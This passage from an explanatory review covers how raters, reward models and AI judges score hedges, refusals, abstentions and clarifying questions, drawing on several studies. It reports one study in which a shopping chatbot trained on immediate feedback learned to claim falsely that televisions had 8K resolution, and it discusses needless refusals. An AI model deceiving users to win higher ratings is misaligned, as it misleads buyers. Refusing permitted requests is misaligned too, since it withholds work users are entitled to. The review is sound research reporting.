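Dropping ties can also remove information about how to decline. Under the legal rule described earlier, two abstentions always tie when the passages lack the answer. Franzone and colleagues discarded ties, so a reward model trained on their pairs can't learn to prefer an abstention that explains what is missing over one that doesn't.

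One argument for forcing a choice is that some ties may reflect a lack of effort or confidence. Among the experts who made aesthetic comparisons, individuals called ties between 0% and 25.7% of the time, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. But an expert who honestly sees no difference will also disagree with a consensus that names a winner.

### Judging a clarifying question by what follows

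Both formats are limited in judging a clarifying question, because its value depends on the rest of the conversation, which hasn't happened yet. This is true whether a rater compares "How much does she weigh?" with an answer that gives a dose or scores it alone.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) propose that raters answer a model's clarifying question and see its next reply before giving a verdict. They tested this with simulated users instead of people. They used questions from Google searches, many of them ambiguous, for which human annotators had recorded one or more acceptable answers. Each simulated user had one of those answers as its target. If the model asked a clarifying question, a second model replied as the user. The first reply's score was the share of simulated users that got their target answer.

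Suppose three owners ask how much prednisone to give their dogs at 5 mg per kilogram, and the dogs weigh 10, 20 and 30 kg. The answer "Give her 50 mg" is right only for the 10 kg dog. Asking "How much does she weigh?" can lead to the right dose for all three, so it scores higher, provided the model then multiplies correctly.

Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three small models to ask clarifying questions, then compared three methods of teaching them which questions were better. The first used an existing reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The other two used simulated conversations with users. The second method scored a question by how likely the model was, after hearing the users' replies, to give the answers they wanted. The third scored it by whether the model's final answers matched the ones the users wanted. They tested the trained models on 1,960 questions,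 using F1 to measure from 0 to 100 how well the final answers matched those the users wanted.

| Model's training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without asking | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, before learning which questions are better | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, trained on scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, trained on the likelihood of the wanted answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
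| Asks, trained on whether the final answers matched | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on whether the final answers matched improved F1 by about 4 to 6 points over judging the question alone. Training on likelihood did better than the reward model for Llama 3 and Gemma, but not for Llama 2. These results suggest the reward model was poor at recognising useful questions. They don't show that it penalised asking, because it only ranked questions against other questions in this comparison.

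The simulation probably exaggerates the value of asking clarifying questions. For Llama 2, asking them raised F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions, where there should be little to clarify. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. But the simulated users knew the answer they wanted, and although the researchers removed replies that stated it outright, others could still have contained hints. A real user asking for Adam Kalai's birthday could say which Kalai they mean, but couldn't hint that the date is in autumn because they don't know it.

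The scoring also gives almost no weight to the user's time. A direct answer is preferred when both responses satisfy the same number of users, but a clarifying question is preferred if it satisfies even slightly more. When Llama 2 could choose between asking and answering, it answered 44% of questions directly. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for random choices at the same rate.

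Another difficulty is that a good question can lead to a bad answer. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that models quickly learned from training when to ask, but often answered incorrectly even after choosing correctly between asking and answering. A rater who judges only the final answer would blame the question for that mistake. Zhang, Knox and Choi reduced this problem by having one separate model write the final answers in all their main comparisons of clarifying questions.

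In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. The assistants were an ordinary Llama model, the same model told to ask questions, and one trained on simulated conversations to choose replies that would help later on. The third assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% over the ordinary model and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

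Users' ratings of the ordinary model fell in the later turns, while ratings of both assistants that asked questions rose. A single rating at the start would have missed this change. But one user complained that the assistant instructed to ask questions had repeated the same ones "over and over". The trained assistant also made suggestions and differed in other ways, so its higher ratings can't be credited to clarifying questions alone.

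Seeing the outcome can change how a person rates the same conversation. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people used a shopping chatbot to look for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Buyers' regret rate |
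|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one had learned to make false claims about products. In an example from the paper, that chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the other truthfully said that none of the options had it. The experiment didn't test clarifying questions or a plain "I don't know", but it shows how a rating given too early can reward a false answer.

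### When raters can abstain

Raters sometimes don't know which reply is right, and most rating formats give them no way to say so. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged AI answers to 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from German medical study cards. They could mark each answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it confidently.

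| Physicians' average difficulty rating (0 = easy, 2 = hard) | Median physician's abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 2.7% |
| Above 0.5, up to 1 | 4.7% |
| Above 1, up to 1.5 | 6.0% |
| Above 1.5 | 13.7% |

Physicians abstained about five times as often on the hardest questions as on the easiest, even though they could see a reference answer. Abstention rates also varied widely among physicians, and on the hardest questions a quarter of them abstained at least 41% of the time.

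The link with difficulty exists partly because the same physicians judged the answers and rated how hard the questions were. A physician who doesn't know enough to judge an answer is likely to call the question hard. The physicians' agreement on difficulty was also low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Nine AI judges could also abstain but rarely did. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, which agreed most with the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 judgements each. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, which agreed least, abstained most often, at 6.4% and 4.2%, but they didn't consistently abstain more on harder questions. So a developer can't rely on an AI judge's abstentions to identify answers a physician should check.

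Philipp and colleagues excluded abstentions when determining the majority verdict. Doing the same with preference votes could reduce the reward for a confident guess. In the invented birthday vote, 73 raters chose the false date and 27 chose "I don't know". If 46 of the 73 had said they couldn't tell, the remaining votes would have split 27–27 and both replies would have earned the same reward. This works only if raters recognise that they can't judge the answer, which is hardest when a wrong answer sounds convincing.

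## Do reward models and AI judges inherit the penalty?

During training, reward models and AI judges score far more replies than people do. A model that has learned raters' bias against declining will apply it to every reply it scores, and may exaggerate that bias or add others. In most tests, these models penalise hedges more heavily than people do. How they score refusals depends on the reason for refusing.

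### Reward models and hedged answers

Zhou and colleagues found a slight bias against hedges in four preference datasets. They also tested the OpenAssistant reward model trained on that data, using it to score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" Each reply contained only an opening, such as "I think it's", with no answer that could be right or wrong.

| Opening | Average reward |
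|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | 0.82 |
| Hedged | −1.86 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the preference data, they chose it only about 54.5% of the time. The reward model therefore learned the direction of the raters' preference but seems to have greatly exaggerated its strength. The true exaggeration is probably smaller than this comparison suggests, because an opening with no answer is unlike the texts the model trained on, and rewards for unfamiliar text can be extreme.

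The finding fits what Zhou and colleagues saw in assistants. Before RLHF, GPT-3 and Llama 2 models used more hedges than emphatic wording, and after RLHF they did the opposite. RLHF changes many things at once, so this doesn't prove that the reward for plain wording caused the shift.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested complete answers. They used five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one and the model that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each answer to a mathematics or knowledge question came in two versions, "The answer is..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." A reward model that can do the task should rank them like this:

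r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

All five models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones, contrary to the last part of this ranking. They also picked the right answer less often when only that answer was hedged, with accuracy falling by an average of 22.6%.

This is stronger evidence of bias than the human preference data, because the answers being compared differ only in the hedge. The models may still have learned to penalize hedging for a sensible reason, if hedged answers in their training data were wrong more often than unhedged ones.

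Reward models also favour confidence expressed as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to replies from RewardBench, a test that pairs better and worse replies to the same prompts. Between copies of the same reply, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher number, even when the reply was the worse of its pair.

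### Repairing the reward for confidence

A reward model converts each reply into a long list of numbers, h, before it computes the final reward. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for hedged answers, subtracted the average for unhedged ones, and so obtained a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each reply:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p has length 1, p · h measures how far the reply points in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of this to remove. With α = 1, the reward can no longer depend on that direction.

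The repair reduced the penalty in all five models, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The repaired models still favoured direct answers on questions where they could tell right answers from wrong ones, but favoured hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

It is hard to choose how much of the direction to remove. In a related test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the label a reward model preferred matched its accuracy. For one 8-billion-parameter model, removing the full direction (α = 1) raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to almost zero. For another model of the same size, α = 1 lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with a repaired reward model, so it is unclear whether such an assistant would hedge at the right times.

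Leng and colleagues did train assistants, using two repairs. One gives the reward model extra training, so that it prefers high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

The model first scores the reply without its confidence statement, giving r̂. The adjustment depends on the running average of recent rewards, r̄, and the stated confidence, s, from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 for claiming 90% confidence. A reply that scores one point below average loses 0.8 for the same claim, but would gain 0.8 for claiming 10%.

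Neither repair checks whether an answer is true. Both assume that a high-scoring reply is a good one, so if the reward model gives a high score to an invented birthday, the assistant gets a bonus for sounding sure of it.

The repairs brought stated confidence closer to accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the average gap between the two for a Llama 3 8B assistant was 17 percentage points after ordinary RLHF, 12 with the retrained reward model and 5 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy stayed at about 77%.

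But the assistant's confidence was no better at showing which answers were wrong. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the same test, AUROC was 0.58 after ordinary RLHF and 0.56 and 0.58 with the repairs. The assistant seems to have learned to claim less confidence overall, which is useful but wouldn't tell a user which answers to check. Results on other tests were mixed.

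### AI judges and hedged answers

AI judges can penalise a hedge even when they are given the correct answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave five judges a question, a reference answer and a reply, and asked whether the reply was correct. In a second test, the judges had no reference answer and chose between a correct reply and an incorrect one. The researchers added common hedges to some replies without changing their content.

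| AI judge | Correct replies accepted, no hedge | Correct replies accepted, hedged | Correct reply chosen, no hedges | Correct reply chosen when only it is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

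The acceptance rates are for replies written by GPT-4. GPT-4o accepted 19 percentage points fewer of these replies when they were hedged. For replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the drop was 6.6 points. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of GPT-4's replies when they were hedged.

In this task, people who had the reference answer did not share this bias. On 100 of the items, their verdicts were 87.3% accurate when the answers had no hedges and 87.0% accurate when they did. With so few items, a penalty of a few points could go unnoticed, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o's.

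Some of the hedges were close to abstentions, though. One reply began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then named an actor. A judge that rejects such a reply may be treating it as a refusal to commit, which is a different mistake from penalizing an uncertain tone.

The effect of the rating format varied by judge. Three judges lost more accuracy when comparing replies, as the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues on assertive rewrites would suggest. But Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o lost more when judging a reply on its own. The two tests used different questions, and only one supplied reference answers, so the format may not explain the difference.

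Hedging can also reverse a ranking of models. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred GPT-4o's replies to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's replies, that fell to 22.8%. The drop is equivalent to losing about 1.6 in reward, more than Arena users' penalty of about 1.05 for technical refusals, though the prompts differed. A developer who relied on this judge would have a strong reason to remove hedges, even accurate ones.

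Larger judges were generally less affected, and all five date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may do better. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark of 12 biases, including a preference for assertive wording. It tested 11 AI judges that write out their verdicts and 7 reward models, and found that bias was still common overall. The benchmark counts only pairs that a judge ranked correctly before the wording changed, which helps separate bias from a lack of knowledge.

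### Refusals: judges compared with users

AI judges penalise safety refusals less than users do, but they penalise technical refusals at least as much. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared GPT-4o's and Llama 3 70B's judgments of Chatbot Arena replies with users' votes.

| Who judged | Change in win rate, safety refusal | Change in win rate, technical refusal |
|---|---|---|
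| Arena users | −37.5 points | −21 points |
| Llama 3 70B | −23 points | −29 points |

The figures for users come from Pasch's earlier analysis of Arena votes. GPT-4o also penalised safety refusals less than users did, and it penalised technical refusals about as much as they did. Both judges penalised technical refusals more than safety refusals, while users did the reverse.

Pasch suggests that the judges favour safety refusals because developers trained them to prefer caution, but the study couldn't test this. The competing answer may also have been harmful in ways that the judges detected but a visitor who wanted that answer ignored.

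Zhang and colleagues' results at first seem to show the opposite. They took MultiPref pairs with prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, kept those on which human raters disagreed, and had an AI judge pick the better reply. When one reply complied and the other refused, the judge usually chose the one that complied. When both refused, its choice depended on how they refused.

| Comparison | Reply | Won | Lost | Tied |
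|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a refusal | Complies | 68% | 18% | 13% |
| Against another refusal | Encourages professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Against another refusal | Proposes a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Against another refusal | Criticises the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Against another refusal | States plainly that it can't comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The results are compatible because a judge can prefer compliance and still penalise refusals less than users do. In Pasch's data, a safety refusal lowers the win rate by 23 points when Llama 3 70B judges and by 37.5 points when users do.

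The reward gaps show a similar pattern. The refusals that Zhang and colleagues tested won 18% of the judge's comparisons and lost 68%, a gap of about −1.3. For Arena users comparing safety refusals with normal answers, the gap was roughly −2.6. But this comparison makes the judge look too lenient relative to people. The MultiPref pairs are ones on which people disagreed, so the human penalty on them was probably much smaller than among Arena users. The judge may even have been harsher than the raters, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the raters' votes on these pairs.

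The 22% figure for plain statements of inability reflects losses to other refusals, not to answers. The prompts were mostly about harmful subjects, where "I can't help with that" usually expresses unwillingness. A judge could mark down such a reply for being curt and still accept "I don't know" as a reply to a factual question.

Pasch's technical refusals are closer to admissions of ignorance. If AI judges treat abstentions the way they treat these refusals, a developer who replaced users' votes with an AI judge's verdicts would reduce the penalty for safety refusals but not for saying "I don't know".

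### Partial compliance and clarifying questions

Reward models can also disagree with people about which kind of refusal is best. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score the kinds of reply they had shown to people. The models often ranked partial compliance last, although people liked it best among the ways of declining. Several put a flat refusal first when the prompt included a malicious motive. Assistants rarely produced partial compliance, and Zheng and colleagues think this is partly because they are trained with such rewards.

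The motive strongly affected the scores. When a question was harmless in itself, most reward models preferred full or partial compliance if the motive was harmless, and flat or explained refusals if it was malicious. For more harmful requests, two of the models ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while others ranked it lower. An assistant's refusals may therefore depend on which reward model its developer used.

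A reward model may be right to give partial compliance a low score, because these replies can be vague or hide the refusal. The human participants also imagined that the motive was their own, while the reward models received it as part of the request. When a user announces a plan to deceive people, a reward model can reasonably score a refusal higher than the user would.

Asking a clarifying question seems to carry a penalty too. Zhang and colleagues took underspecified prompts from a test called CoCoNot and had an AI judge score each reply on its own, out of 10. Replies that covered several possible readings averaged 8.48, and replies that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. For the question about a dog's prednisone, the first kind of reply might list doses for several weights, and the second would ask how much the dog weighs.

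The judge scored each reply separately, so the difference isn't due to comparing the clarifying question with a fuller reply. But replies that cover several readings are probably longer, and AI judges often reward length. The judge also didn't see what happened after the user answered.

### Confident verdicts on disputed pairs

When raters disagree about whether a model should have declined, a reward model could reflect this by giving similar rewards to the reply that declines and the one that answers. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models do this poorly. They trained several on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, then compared the results for pairs of replies with different levels of rater agreement. They also measured how often an AI judge named a winner instead of calling a tie.

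| Human verdict on the pair | AI judge named a winner, MultiPref | AI judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 | Reward model's score gap, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% | 1.57 |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% | 0.86 |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% | 1.22 |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% | 1.34 |

The last column is for a reward model trained to predict the average score on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap between its scores for the two answers was 85% as large on strongly disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. The AI judge was at least as decisive on the strongly disputed pairs as on the agreed ones, although it called more ties where people had also called ties.

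Training a Bradley–Terry model on every vote instead of the majority's choice made it less decisive on all kinds of pairs, but it still didn't separate disputed pairs from agreed ones. The average probability it gave to its preferred reply fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed MultiPref pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

An ordinary reward model has only one number for each reply, so it can't distinguish a reply that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of raters love and half hate. Zhang and colleagues propose predicting two numbers, a mean μ for how much people like the reply on average and a variance σ² for how much their opinions differ. The reward gap between replies A and B then follows a bell curve with:

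mean = μA − μB

variance = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The correlation ρ accounts for raters who judge similar replies alike. In training, ρ depends on the share of raters who called the pair of replies a tie.

The model converts this curve into predicted votes. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the means and variances so that the predicted votes match the real ones.

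Suppose that a guess and "I don't know" have equal means. A Bradley–Terry model would predict only that each has a 50% chance of winning. If the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.5, the new model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and hardly any will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, split equally between the two replies.

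To find disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues compute:

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

A low value suggests a dispute, because the means are close or the variances are large. The researchers chose the weight λ using separate data. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small reward gap as the sign of a dispute.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
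|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, older training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new training method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicts the spread of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy is how often the model predicts a rater's preferred reply. AUROC here is the chance that the model ranks a strongly disputed pair as more divisive than an agreed one. The ordinary models' AUROC was slightly worse than chance. The new mean-and-variance model had a higher AUROC without losing accuracy. The older training method, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, lost a lot of accuracy.

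The best result on HelpSteer2 came from a model that predicts what share of raters will give each score from 1 to 5. It classifies a reply as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely. The model needs separate scores for each reply, so it can't be trained on MultiPref's comparisons.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. If the scores for disputed and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 20% of agreed pairs would catch about a third of the strongly disputed ones. A developer who filtered training data this way would discard many useful pairs and keep most of the strongly disputed ones.

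A high variance also doesn't show why people disagree. A good mean-and-variance model would flag the pair in the invented birthday vote as disputed, although the majority had trusted a false date. Dropping the pair would remove the reward for the false date but also discard the votes of the people who had found the error. Zhang and colleagues didn't train an assistant with these rewards, so the effect on how often an assistant declines is unknown.

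### Removing disputed prompts from benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also use the method to clean up tests that rely on AI judges. They ran their score-predicting model on five leading assistants' replies to WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. They then averaged the predicted divisiveness for each prompt and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages, about 5% of the benchmark.

For 21 of the 50 prompts, some assistants had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's AI judge preferred the complying reply every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. An assistant had asked for clarification in six of those, and its reply lost in five. An assistant that consistently refused certain requests, or asked for clarification when a prompt was unclear, would therefore lose points on this benchmark.

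Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving such prompts out of general tests of ability. However, people didn't vote on these replies. The reward model predicted that people would disagree about them, and the researchers confirmed only that the prompts were of a kind that often divides raters. In some of the 21 cases, most people might have agreed with the judge that the refusal was unnecessary.

Removing the prompts would stop the benchmark from penalising needless refusals and questions as well as justified ones. A developer would then need a separate test, with a stated rule about when to decline, to find out whether an assistant refuses and asks questions at the right times.
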